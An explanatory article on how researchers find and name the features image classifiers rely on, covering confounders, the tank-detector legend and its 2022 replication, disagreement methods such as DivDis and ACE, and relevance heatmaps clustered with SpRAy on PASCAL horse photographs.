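# Finding and naming the features an image classifier learns from its training data

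## What it means for a classifier to rely on a feature

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and outputs one label from a fixed list, such as "tram" or "bus". Its makers collect a training set, a large number of correctly labeled pictures, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs match those labels as often as possible. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which process a picture in a series of layers, each turning the numbers it receives into new ones. The list of numbers from a late layer is an embedding of the picture, and pictures that the network treats alike have similar embeddings. The final layer computes the label from the embedding.

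The makers choose the pictures and the labels, but not which properties of the pictures the procedure will use. Suppose most of the trams in a training set happen to stand in the rain. Wet streets then help predict "tram", and a classifier that depends on them will do well on the training set and just as well on test pictures from the same collection. It will do worse on pictures taken on dry days. Rain is a confounder here because it goes with the label in the training data but is not what the makers wanted the label to mark. Researchers have built many tools for finding confounders automatically, which differ in how much work they leave to a person.

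### Which features training picks up

A feature, in the broad sense, is any property of an input that can help to predict its label, whether or not people have a word for it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, formally define a feature as any function *f* that turns an input *x* into a number. If there are two labels, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, and *f* is scaled to have mean zero and variance one, the feature is useful when the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) over the data is greater than zero. Training lowers a loss, which measures error on the training set, and in this framework any useful feature helps to lower it, whether or not it is something people would recognize, such as a tail or a pair of ears.

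In an experiment reported in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", researchers altered ordinary photographs so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough that a trained network output a wrong class. They then labelled each photograph with that wrong class. To a person, the resulting training set looks entirely mislabelled, yet a new network trained on it classified unaltered test photographs with good accuracy. The new network must have learned features from the alterations that also occur in normal photographs, so some of the features a classifier uses may have no name.

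Any useful feature lowers the loss, but that alone does not determine which one a classifier relies on when several are available. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They generated pictures containing a circle and a square, made the colour of each shape predictive of the label, and varied the sizes. ResNet-18, a common image network, relied on the larger shape more than a statistically optimal classifier would, even when that shape's colour was the less reliable guide. Backgrounds usually fill more of a photograph than the object does, and Hermann and colleagues suggest that this may be why classifiers so often rely on backgrounds.

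The amount of training data also affects which features a classifier relies on. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression, where a complex rule takes longer to write down and is worth using only if it shortens the description of the labels by more than the added length. Their theory predicts that small training sets lead to simple shortcuts and larger ones to complex features. In some ranges of training set size, though, more data leads the network to complex but unreliable cues from the surroundings.

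### Correlation in the data, reliance in the model

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, study text classifiers, but their definitions carry over to pictures. An attribute *A* has a spurious correlation with the label *Y* when

P(*Y* = *y* | *A* = *a*) ≠ P(*Y* = *y*),

that is, when knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. Anyone can compute this from the data without having a model at all. A trained model may rely on only some of the attributes that pass, where a model relies on a feature if changing that feature alone changes its output. The inequality is also quite undemanding. It holds for the current collector on a tram's roof as much as for rain, so the word "spurious" already takes a judgement about what the label ought to mark.

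In an invented set of 1,000 pictures, half show trams. Of the 500 rainy pictures, 400 show trams, so P(tram) is 0.5 and P(tram | rain) is 0.8. Of two classifiers, one depends on the roof of the vehicle and the other depends partly on rain.

| Pictures | Number | "Tram" outputs, roof classifier | "Tram" outputs, rain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trams in rain | 400 | 360 | 396 |
| Trams in dry weather | 100 | 90 | 54 |
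| Buses in rain | 100 | 10 | 46 |
| Buses in dry weather | 400 | 40 | 4 |

Both classifiers are right on 900 pictures out of 1,000, and the correlation in the data is the same for both. They differ on buses in rain, where the rain suggests "tram" but the correct label is "bus". The rain classifier labels 46% of those buses "tram", compared with 1% of the dry ones. The roof classifier labels 10% of buses "tram" in either weather. Ravuru and Srivastava use this comparison as a screen.

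Comparing rainy pictures with dry ones is only a screen, because they differ in other ways too. Rainy pictures are darker, and the vehicles in them have their headlights on. Establishing that a classifier relies on rain requires removing the rain and leaving the rest of the picture unchanged. Ravuru and Srivastava do the equivalent for text. They use a language model to rewrite each example without the suspect pattern but with the same meaning, then measure how far the probability of the associated label falls. On a task about whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, ten patterns passed their statistical tests. BERT, a language model trained for the task, relied on nine of them, and RoBERTa, a closely related model with the same training data, relied on six. Neither model relied on one pattern ("always" or "every" in the first sentence, "never" or "no" in the second), although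 it multiplied the odds of its label by ten. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that an edit cannot hold every other property of the text fixed, so the fall in probability is an upper limit on what the pattern itself contributes.

A cruder option with pictures is to suppress a whole kind of information and measure how much accuracy remains. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) did this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* to test a well-known conclusion of Geirhos and colleagues, who had blended the shape of one object with the texture of another and found that networks mostly went by texture. Burgert and colleagues object that a forced choice shows which cue a classifier follows when the two conflict, which can differ from how much it needs either cue on normal pictures. With texture smoothed away, a standard ResNet-50 network kept 80% of its accuracy. When they cut the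 pictures into small patches and shuffled them, which destroys local shape, it kept 28%, while people kept 76%. The network's two figures are not quite comparable, because by the paper's own measurements the smoothing left about half of the texture and the shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape.

### Separating, naming, verifying

All of these tests check for a feature that someone already suspected, such as rain or texture. Finding a feature that nobody has thought of takes three steps.

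Separating means finding a group of pictures that belong together, or a direction in the embedding along which pictures change consistently. A common method is clustering, which groups pictures with similar embeddings without using their labels. Other methods look for a slice, a subset of the data on which the model makes many errors. The result is a set of pictures with no description. Naming means putting into words what those pictures have in common. Verification means testing, on new or altered pictures, whether the named feature changes the model's output. A typical test uses a counterfactual image, a version of a picture altered in one respect.

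Each step can fail even when the others succeed. A method may correctly group images of trams in the rain, but a person looking at them might name the shared feature "rain", "dark pictures", "headlights" or "November". Even the right name may fail verification, because an embedding can contain information about rain that the final layer does not use.

*UNMASK* names a pattern and separates out the examples that have it in almost the same step. A language model proposes each pattern as a short piece of code, and running the code picks out the examples. This is convenient, but it limits the method to patterns that can be written as code, and Ravuru and Srivastava note that topic and style cannot be.

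### From a logo to the weather

Image features range from pixel-level patterns, which a program can compute directly from the pixel values, to concept-level features, which look different from image to image, so no fixed pixel pattern defines them. A local mark, such as a logo in the same corner of every photograph, is at the pixel-level end of this range. A statistic of the whole image, such as average brightness, comes next and is also a pixel-level pattern. No single pixel determines its value, but a one-line formula can compute it.

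Weather is a good example. *WorldUAV* (2026), a paper on generating synthetic drone data, includes written criteria for sorting pictures by weather. Rain may show as falling water, wet roads, raindrops, umbrellas or "other clear indications", while sun shows as a bright sky and well-defined shadows. If a fixed camera photographs a street on a sunny afternoon and again on a rainy one, the sky turns grey, the shadows vanish, the asphalt darkens and begins to reflect, and umbrellas appear, but the outlines of the buildings, kerb and lamp posts stay the same. In another rainy picture, taken from inside a café, the only evidence of rain is a few drops on the window. The two rainy pictures may have no pixels in common that indicate rain.

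The boundary between weather and simple pixel statistics is not sharp, however. *Heuristic Style Transfer for Real-Time, Efficient Weather Attribute Detection* (2026) reviews older weather classifiers, several of which used little more than brightness, contrast, colour and measures of haze. One of them combined sky colour, shadow sharpness, reflections and contrast, and had to keep track of which cues each picture contained. Pixel statistics are therefore partly correlated with the weather, which makes it hard to name the feature a classifier relies on. A classifier that depends only on brightness will behave on most pictures as though it relied on weather, and showing that it doesn't requires a test such as an artificially darkened sunny scene.

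Clothing style is even less directly tied to pixel values. *Item Region-based Style Classification Network (IRSN)* (Choi, Kwon and Kim, 2025) shows two photographs of a woman in a hat and a dress with a similar overall shape. Experts class one as feminine because of the belt and waistline, and the other as ethnic because of the strong colours and folk-like pattern. A third photograph, also classed as feminine, looks like neither. Colour alone does not determine the style, since navy appears in the descriptions of both the "conservative" and the "natural" style. Choi and colleagues' network analyses head, top, bottom and shoes separately, then combines the results with an analysis of the whole picture. Across six standard networks, this raised accuracy by an average of 6.9% for women's styles and 7.6% for men's, which is consistent with style depending partly on how the items go together.

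### Where, but not what

The most familiar tool for examining a classifier is the heatmap, an image that marks how much each pixel contributed to the output. A heatmap shows almost everything we need to know about a feature such as a logo in a corner, but much less about a concept-level feature. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) makes the general objection that knowing which part of an image a network uses does not reveal what the network does with it. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) give the example of a heatmap for a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker. It marks the bird's black eye and red stripe, but a viewer still cannot tell whether colour or shape determined the output. Heatmaps for birds almost always mark the head or upper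 body, whatever the bird.

Suppose a classifier of occupations outputs "lawyer" for a man in a navy suit, and the heatmap marks his torso. The heatmap cannot show whether the classifier used the suit's colour, cut or formality, because all three involve the same pixels. Counterfactual images can separate some of these features, for example by turning the jacket orange while keeping the cut, or changing the neckline while keeping the colour. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) reports that a classifier of outfits associates a V-neck with "casual" and a boat neck with "formal". Formality, however, cannot be changed alone, because a suit cannot become informal while its cut, cloth and colour all stay the same. The nearest substitute is to try many outfits that are equally formal but otherwise different, and check whether the output stays the same. Changing attributes one at a time can also miss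 their joint effect. *Explaining in Diffusion* reports that some attributes barely move a classifier's score individually but clearly move it when they change together.

### Putting words to a group of pictures

Automatic naming requires a way to compare images with text, usually CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and both output lists of numbers of the same length. OpenAI trained them on 400 million captioned images to match the images in each batch with their captions. Images and texts therefore share a single embedding space, where the text "a photo of a cat" lies close to a picture of a cat (*Generative Models*, 2026). To name a cluster, one can average the embeddings of its images and find the nearest phrase in a list of candidates.

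*Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) shows that CLIP's images and texts occupy separate regions of their single embedding space, with a clean boundary between them. It also gives an example in which rewording a caption without changing its meaning changes CLIP's classification of an image. The name CLIP selects for a feature may therefore depend partly on how the candidate names were phrased.

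The feature a classifier is said to rely on also depends on which candidate concepts are considered. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, discusses a method that matches parts of a network against a fixed list of concepts. The method found "airplane" in a network whose task was to recognise scenes such as hangars. Räz applies the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's argument that the best of a limited set of hypotheses may still be false, because the true one may be missing. People could instead look at the images and choose their own words, but Räz, drawing on W. V. Quine, points out that the same region of an image fits many descriptions, so the network may respond to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where a person sees a plane.

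"The model learned the concept *airplane*" is thus partly a statement about the person who says it. The network has a pattern of numbers that rises for certain pictures, and a person chose the word for it. Achtibat and colleagues find example pictures for individual parts of a network, label the parts "red spot" and "black eyes", and say that the labels rest on their subjective understanding of the examples. Testing can narrow the choice of names. Showing the hangar network a plane without bars, or a striped pipe, would help distinguish between its two descriptions, but no picture can distinguish between two names that fit exactly the same pictures. Räz recommends using several methods with different weaknesses and having more confidence in a concept that they find independently, though he says even this is not absolute confirmation.

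## A tank detector whose labels fit several features

The best-known example of a classifier that learned the wrong feature is a story about tanks. Researchers working for the US Army train a neural network on photographs of tanks hidden among trees and photographs of trees alone. The network perfectly sorts both the training pictures and a second batch the researchers had held back. Then the Army tries it on new photographs, and it does no better than chance. Somebody notices that the photographer took all the tank pictures on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. The second batch didn't reveal this because it had the same confounder.

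### Where the story came from

The tank detector story is probably untrue. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, by Gwern Branwen, collects about twenty versions, and almost every detail varies. The tanks are in sunshine in a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus and under cloud in Neil Fraser's 1998 version. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, blamed a difference in how two rolls of film had been developed. In other versions, the detector relies on the angle of the shadows, or the tanks are plywood. One man remembers hearing a version about pigeons in 1984. No version leads back to a published experiment. *Detecting Tanks*, by Jeff Kaufman, quotes the Dreyfus article, which introduces the story as a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus's 1992 book tells the story without that word.

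Branwen's best guess is that the story began with a question from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In 2013 Fredkin recalled a meeting in Los Angeles some fifty years earlier, where a speaker described a network that could detect tanks. Fredkin suggested from the audience that it had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Branwen infers that the talk concerned work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who published a tank recognition system for aerial photographs in 1964. The Army then classified their final reports, so nobody could publish an answer, and people retelling the story came to present Fredkin's suspicion as a finding. If the talk did concern Kanal's project, the suspicion was probably wrong, because a 1962 report from that project describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness from the pictures.

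Classifiers do make this kind of mistake, though. Branwen quotes the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich, whose project photographed 54 classes of insects in vials of alcohol. Student workers photographed the vials one box at a time, and each box held a single class. The alcohol contained bubbles that differed from day to day. The resulting classifier was surprisingly accurate, but a heatmap showed that it was using the bubbles instead of the insects.

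### The replication of 2022

In 2022 a start-up, Aligned AI, built the biased data set that the story describes. In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman collected pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days. They used these to fine-tune CLIP, an image model, which means they continued training a network that had already learned from a large general collection. The tuned model separated the training pictures perfectly. They then ran it on unlabelled pictures in which tanks and brightness were less closely correlated, and ranked 30 of these by how confident the model was that they showed a tank. The model no longer separated the pictures cleanly, and many of those it ranked as most likely to show a tank had no tank in them.

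The company's software then produced another classifier, which fitted the same training labels but used a different feature. To identify that feature, Leask and colleagues looked for the unlabelled pictures on which the old and new classifiers disagreed most, in both directions. They thought the two most extreme pictures were enough to show that the new classifier was detecting tanks. It also classified the unlabelled pictures correctly.

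This is a demonstration more than an experiment, since Leask and colleagues report neither accuracy figures nor the number of pictures they used. They infer that the old classifier relied on brightness from how the ranking looks. They did not darken a picture of a tank and run the classifier again, so reliance on brightness is likely but untested. Still, the result bears on Branwen's prediction that a modern network would be unlikely to fail in exactly this way. Training often brightens and darkens pictures at random, which makes overall brightness a poor guide, and a network that has already learned about edges and shapes should find tanks easier to learn. The CLIP model had already learned about edges and shapes but apparently failed anyway. Leask and colleagues do not say whether they varied the brightness during tuning.

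They did not publish the algorithm either. A reader who asked for technical details was told they would be in a forthcoming paper. The closest match is *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025), which describes a patent-pending method partly funded by Aligned AI. Armstrong and Gorman are among its authors, but none of its data sets contains tanks, and it does not establish that this was the software used in 2022.

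### Hundreds of features for one set of labels

Stuart Armstrong explained the underlying problem with a simpler task in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. Each picture contains two handwritten digits, one above the other. The label is "zero" if both are zeros and "one" if both are ones. A person sees two features that could explain the labels, the top digit and the bottom digit, but any piece of either digit, such as the upper left curve of the top zero, would fit the labels equally well. Hundreds of features fit, and no amount of further training data of the same kind would favour one over another.

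Unlabelled pictures of a different kind can narrow down the possible features. Suppose that some new pictures have a zero above a one and others have a one above a zero. A classifier that uses the top digit and one that uses the bottom digit will give different outputs. Two classifiers that use different curves of the top zero will still agree on every picture, so for these pictures they might as well be the same classifier. If the new pictures instead combined the left half of a zero with the right half of a one, the two curves would no longer always appear together, and these classifiers could be told apart too. Armstrong argues that when people see two features in the data rather than two hundred, they are judging which combinations are worth considering.

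Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, express the same idea formally. They start with the enormous set of all functions whose average error on the training distribution is at most some small number ε. The training labels can't be used to tell these functions apart. They then take *n* unlabelled pictures and count two functions as equivalent if they give the same output on every picture. With two possible labels, at most 2ⁿ distinct functions remain.

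### Diversify and Disambiguate

Lee and colleagues built a method called DivDis on this idea. It looks for a few of these functions, and a person then chooses one. DivDis uses a single network with several final layers, called heads. All the heads receive the same embedding of a picture, but each computes its own label from it. Each training step uses a batch of labelled pictures and a batch of unlabelled ones, and lowers the sum of three terms.

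The cross-entropy term trains each head to fit the labels. It is the average of −log *q* over the labelled pictures in the batch, where *q* is the probability the head gives to a picture's correct label. On its own, this term would let all the heads learn the same easy feature.

The mutual-information term keeps the heads apart, and uses only the unlabelled pictures. For two heads, let *p*(*a*, *b*) be the share of pictures for which one head outputs *a* and the other outputs *b*, and let *p*₁(*a*) and *p*₂(*b*) be the shares for each head separately. The term is

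I = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) · log [ *p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*₁(*a*) · *p*₂(*b*)) ],

where the sum runs over all combinations of labels. It is zero when the heads are statistically independent, so that knowing one head's output gives no help in guessing the other's. In practice the heads output probabilities rather than definite labels, and the program averages the products of these probabilities over the batch.

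Lee and colleagues reject the seemingly simpler approach of rewarding the heads for disagreeing as often as possible, because a head that always outputs the opposite of another head uses exactly the same feature. Mutual information is as high for two heads that always disagree as for two that always agree.

A regularisation term, which is optional, prevents a head from becoming independent in a trivial way, by giving every unlabelled picture the same label. It measures how far the head's overall proportions of labels are from expected proportions *p*(*y*), which are usually those of the training set. Altogether, the training procedure minimises

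Σᵢ L_xent(*f*ᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(*f*ᵢ, *f*ⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ L_reg(*f*ᵢ),

where *f*ᵢ is the *i*-th head and the researcher sets the weights λ₁ and λ₂.

Training produces several heads that all fit the labels, so choosing between them requires information from outside the training data. DivDis ranks the unlabelled pictures by how much the heads disagree about them, and a person labels the top few. The head that gets the most of these right becomes the final classifier. Labelling a random sample also works but wastes effort on pictures that all the heads classify the same way.

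### A worked example with four pictures

Suppose the labelled pictures show only bright tanks and dark forests, as in the replication, and there are four unlabelled pictures, one for each combination of brightness and content. The bright tank and the dark forest resemble the training pictures, so a head that fits the labels will almost certainly get them right. It could give either label to the dark tank and either label to the bright forest, so there are four possible heads.

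| Unlabelled picture | Brightness head | Tank head | "Bright and tank" head | "Bright or tank" head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright tank | tank | tank | tank | tank |
| Dark tank | forest | tank | forest | tank |
| Bright forest | tank | forest | forest | tank |
| Dark forest | forest | forest | forest | forest |

If both heads of a network learn brightness, each output determines the other and the mutual information is 1 bit (using logarithms to base 2). If one learns brightness and the other learns tanks, each of the four combinations of outputs occurs once. Every *p*(*a*, *b*) is then ¼, which equals ½ · ½, so the mutual information is zero. No other pair of columns reaches zero. The mutual information is about 0.12 bits for "bright and tank" with "bright or tank", and about 0.31 bits for each of the four remaining pairs. Lowering the mutual-information term therefore pushes the network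 towards one brightness head and one tank head, even though nobody specified either feature.

One human label is now enough to choose between the heads. They disagree only about the dark tank and the bright forest, so the program selects one of these for a person to label. If the person labels the dark tank "tank", the tank head is right and the brightness head is wrong. A label for the bright tank would not have helped choose between them, since both heads classify it correctly.

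The mutual information of zero depends on the mix of pictures. With ten unlabelled pictures showing four bright tanks, four dark forests, one dark tank and one bright forest, the brightness head and the tank head agree on eight of the ten, and their mutual information is about 0.28 bits. Training can reduce it only by making the heads disagree on pictures where the two features agree, which distorts both heads.

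### How well it works

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures that researchers pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. In the version used for this test, every labelled waterbird is on water and every labelled landbird is on land, while the unlabelled pictures include all four combinations. Performance is usually measured as accuracy on the combination the classifier is least accurate on, and by this measure DivDis reached 82.4%. Two networks trained independently reached 34.8%, and using human labels to choose the better of the two raised this only to 36.0%. Human labels for choosing a head are useful only if training has already produced one worth choosing, but then very few are needed. DivDis with 4 labels did better than two other methods with 128.

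The results are weaker with more features. In another test, each picture was a collage of four small images, all of which matched the label in training. One head of a four-head DivDis network was 99.4% accurate on the handwritten digits, but the best head for the photographs of objects was only 53.4% accurate, hardly better than guessing. A network trained directly on that part of the collage reached 68.7%, so the photographs contained enough information to do better.

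*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) examined DivDis and D-BAT, a similar method that *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) proposed in the same year as DivDis. D-BAT trains separate networks one after another and rewards each for disagreeing with the earlier ones as much as possible. DivDis worked best when the intended feature and the confounder agreed on half of the unlabelled pictures, as in the four-picture example, and D-BAT worked best when they agreed on none. With other mixtures, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. This is a problem because someone who has not yet identified the confounder can't easily check how often it occurs.

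Benoit and colleagues also prove that disagreement alone does not guarantee a useful classifier. For *n* unlabelled pictures with two possible labels, there can be 2*n* − 1 classifiers such that any two agree on at most half of the pictures and none is right on more than half. With four pictures, there can be seven such classifiers. The four-picture example avoided this only because two of its pictures resembled the training set. When DivDis finds a meaningful feature, this is partly because the network's design and earlier training make some features easier to learn than others.

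The experiments support this. Switching from the best network to the second best lowered the score by 10 to 20 points, and no network was best on both data sets. In one test of D-BAT, they changed only the unlabelled pictures. With one unlabelled set, a simple fully connected network scored 89% and ResNet-18 scored 57%; with the other, the scores were 55% and 77%. Adding heads or networks did not help on their data. Lee and colleagues did get better results on the collages with four heads than with two, but they had built the collages with exactly four features.

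ACE, the method that Armstrong and Gorman helped to develop, addresses the dependence on the mixture. Its user sets a minimum share of unlabelled pictures on which the features disagree. This minimum determines how many pictures the program selects for each way two heads can disagree. The program selects the pictures on which the heads are already closest to disagreeing in that way, and trains them to disagree confidently about only those. With ten pictures and a minimum of 20%, it would ideally select the dark tank and the bright forest.

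Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on the ordinary version of Waterbirds, where a few training pictures break the pattern. With a limit of 50%, one ACE head identified the bird with 92.8% accuracy and the other identified the background with 90.7%, compared with 91.0% and 72.9% for DivDis. The background head's accuracy matters most for discovering a confounder, because a head that only half follows the background will produce confusing examples. ACE does poorly when the true share of disagreements is below the chosen limit, and Daniels and colleagues' procedure for estimating that share still involves a rather arbitrary threshold. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, point out that the compute required is a further problem for methods of this family. DivDis needs comparatively little, about twice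 the compute of an ordinary training step, because its heads share one network.

### From a disagreement to a name

None of these methods names the features it separates. DivDis returns numbered heads, and a person can label the picture of the dark tank without knowing that the other head uses brightness. That may be enough to get a better classifier, but to find out what the old classifier had learned, someone has to look at the pictures on which the heads disagree and name the feature each head uses.

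Naming the feature was easy in the tank replication, partly because Leask and colleagues had chosen the confounder themselves. A stranger who saw only a bright forest and a dark tank would have the same trouble choosing a name as with the trams in the rain, because the forest picture may also have more sky, more green and no metal. More pictures would help only if they showed some of these features without the others. If every vehicle in the unlabelled set is a tank, the method can't distinguish "tank", "vehicle" and "caterpillar tracks", just as it couldn't distinguish the curves of Armstrong's zero. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness: heads can fit the labels but learn to disagree based on something unrelated to the task.

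Lee and colleagues suggest that a person could also choose between heads by looking at heatmaps, without new labels. They tried this on pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. One head's heatmap marked the digit and the other's marked the photograph, so a single picture was enough to tell them apart. Brightness isn't confined to one part of a picture, and Branwen expects a brightness detector's heatmap to mark pixels all over it, which would at least warn a researcher that the network was not relying on the tank.

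The network in the legend learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones, but the one in the replication, according to its makers, learned brightness. Separating weather from brightness would take unlabelled pictures in which the two don't match, such as an underexposed photograph of a sunlit clearing or one of a field of bright snow under an overcast sky. It would probably also take a third head, since tanks, brightness and weather would be three different ways to explain the labels. It is doubtful that this head would learn the weather, given how poorly DivDis did on the photographs in the collages. The replication shows that a disagreement method can separate an object from a pixel-level pattern, but it didn't test the method with real weather.

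## Horse photographs and the clustering of heatmaps

Disagreement methods train new classifiers to find out what else could fit the labels, whereas Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) keeps the existing classifier and groups its heatmaps. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) introduced SpRAy in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. The paper's main example of a classifier that is right for the wrong reason also involves horses.

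The horse photographs come from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes that researchers had used for years to compare image classifiers. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined two classifiers, a Fisher vector classifier and a neural network. The Fisher vector classifier, an older design, describes the edges in many small patches of a picture, summarises these descriptions for the whole picture and for seven smaller areas of it, and combines the results in a weighted sum. The neural network was first trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of labelled photographs, and then fine-tuned on PASCAL pictures. The two did about equally well on horses. Their average precision, which measures how consistently a classifier ranks pictures of a class above all others, was 80.5% and 81.6% respectively, so the test results did not show that they relied on different features.

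### Tracing a score back to the pixels

The heatmaps come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a classifier's score for a class among the pixels of the picture. It starts at the output and works backwards. If neuron *j* has relevance *R*ⱼ, each neuron *i* that feeds into it receives a share in proportion to its contribution *z*ᵢⱼ, which is usually its own output multiplied by the weight of the connection:

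*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ ( *z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ ) · *R*ⱼ.

Each layer passes on exactly as much relevance as it receives, so the relevances of all the pixels add up to the original score.

A tiny invented network has three inputs, for three parts of a photograph: the horse's head (value 2), the grass (1) and a mark in the corner (3). It has two inner neurons, A and B:

A = 1 · head + 2 · grass = 4

B = 1 · grass + 1 · mark = 4

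"Horse" score = 0.5 · A + 2 · B = 10

A contributes 2 to the score and B contributes 8, so their relevances are 2 and 8. Head and grass contribute equally to A, so each receives half of A's relevance. The mark supplies three quarters of B's input, so it receives three quarters of B's relevance.

| Part of the picture | Relevance through A | Relevance through B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse's head | 1 | 0 | 1 |
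| Grass | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Mark in the corner | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Sum | 2 | 8 | 10 |

Erasing the mark would lower the score by exactly 6, because this network only adds. Real networks also contain thresholds. Suppose B outputs only the amount by which its input exceeds 2. The score is then 6 and the mark's relevance is 3, but erasing the mark lowers the score by 4, because what remains of B's input is below the threshold. Relevance is a good guide to where to look, but showing that a network relies on a feature requires altering the picture and measuring how the score changes.

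Relevance can also be negative, meaning that part of a picture counts against the class. The Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for "boat" mark the water as evidence for a boat and often mark the boats themselves as evidence against one, because they hide the water. When Lapuschkin and colleagues gave this classifier a picture of a shipwreck on land, it output "aeroplane".

### From heatmaps to groups

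SpRAy analyzes one class at a time. It computes a heatmap for each picture, divides it into a 20 × 20 grid, and adds up the relevance in each square. This makes all the heatmaps the same size and reduces each to 400 numbers. Lapuschkin and colleagues got much the same results with grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50.

The program then links each heatmap to the *k* heatmaps most similar to it, where *k* is the logarithm of the number of pictures and therefore small. These links form a graph. To find groups in it, SpRAy uses spectral clustering, a standard method based on a matrix called the graph Laplacian,

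*L* = *D* − *W*,

where *W* has a 1 for each pair of linked heatmaps and a 0 for every other pair, and *D* lists how many links each heatmap has. An eigenvector of *L* gives every heatmap a number in such a way that applying *L* multiplies all of these numbers by the same factor, the eigenvalue.

Groups show up in the smallest eigenvalues. Suppose one group of heatmaps has no links to the rest, and give each of its members a 1 and every other heatmap a 0. For each heatmap, *L* multiplies its number by its number of links and subtracts the numbers of its neighbours. The result is zero everywhere, so this is an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero. Every isolated group adds one such zero. If a few links connect two groups, one of the zeros becomes a small positive number. Six heatmaps are enough to see the pattern:

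| Links between six heatmaps | Eigenvalues of *L* | Largest early jump |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate trios | 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 | after the second |
| The same trios with one link between them | 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3, 4.56 | after the second |
| Every heatmap linked to every other | 0, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | after the first |

Such a jump is called an eigengap, and its position suggests how many groups there are. The eigenvectors show which heatmap belongs to which group. In the second row, the eigenvector for 0.44 has positive numbers for one trio and negative numbers for the other. With real data, an ordinary clustering program uses these numbers to group the heatmaps. Lapuschkin and colleagues use a normalised version of *L* so they can compare classes with different numbers of pictures.

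Finally, they draw a map with t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which places similar items close together on a flat page. The map is for people to look at, and the clustering does not depend on it.

### Four ways to recognise a horse

Of the 20 classes, "horse" had the clearest signs of separate groups in the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps, with jumps after the third and fourth eigenvalues. Lapuschkin and colleagues looked at the groups and described four strategies:

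- The classifier detects a horse and its rider.
- It detects a source tag, a line of text naming the picture's origin, in upright pictures.
- It detects hurdles and other surroundings of a riding competition.
- It detects a source tag in wide pictures.

About a fifth of the horse photographs came from the same online archive of horse pictures and have the tag at the bottom. It had gone unnoticed for almost a decade. For the neural network's heatmaps, the largest jump came after the first eigenvalue, which suggests a single group. Clustering the photographs themselves gave the same result.

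To test whether the classifiers relied on the tag, Lapuschkin and colleagues edited it out of a horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier no longer detected a horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. They also pasted the tag into a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, where the Fisher vector classifier had correctly detected no horse. With the tag added, the classifier detected one. Since the edits changed little except the tag, they are strong evidence that the Fisher vector classifier relied on it, at least for the pictures they tried. Across the whole class, the Fisher vector classifier also found a considerably larger share of the horses in pictures with a tag than in pictures without one, while the neural network was largely unaffected.

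The same comparison is misleading for hurdles. Both classifiers seemed to do better when a hurdle was present, but only the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps marked the hurdle. The neural network's heatmaps marked the horse and the rider's knees. Photographers tend to capture jumping horses from the front, in mid-air, so pictures with hurdles also show horses in a particular pose, which may be what helps the network.

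Lapuschkin and colleagues offer two explanations for why only one classifier learned to use the tag. The Fisher vector classifier keeps separate numbers for different areas of the picture, which makes it easy to learn that something in the lower left goes with "horse". The neural network had also been trained on many more animals, since ImageNet has classes for zebras and sorrel horses, so it needed to learn less from the PASCAL pictures.

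### The strip of sky around the aeroplanes

Lapuschkin and colleagues had already noticed the tag while going through heatmaps by hand, so finding it again shows that SpRAy can recover a known confounder. The aeroplanes are stronger evidence for the method, because there it led them to something they had missed when they inspected the neural network's heatmaps for all 20 classes.

The eigenvalues for the network's aeroplane heatmaps had several unusually large jumps. In one small group of pictures, the relevance lay along the top and bottom edges. The network accepts only square pictures, so its makers had shrunk each photograph and filled the missing strips by repeating the pixels at its border. If the photograph shows an aeroplane in flight, this usually produces a plain blue band.

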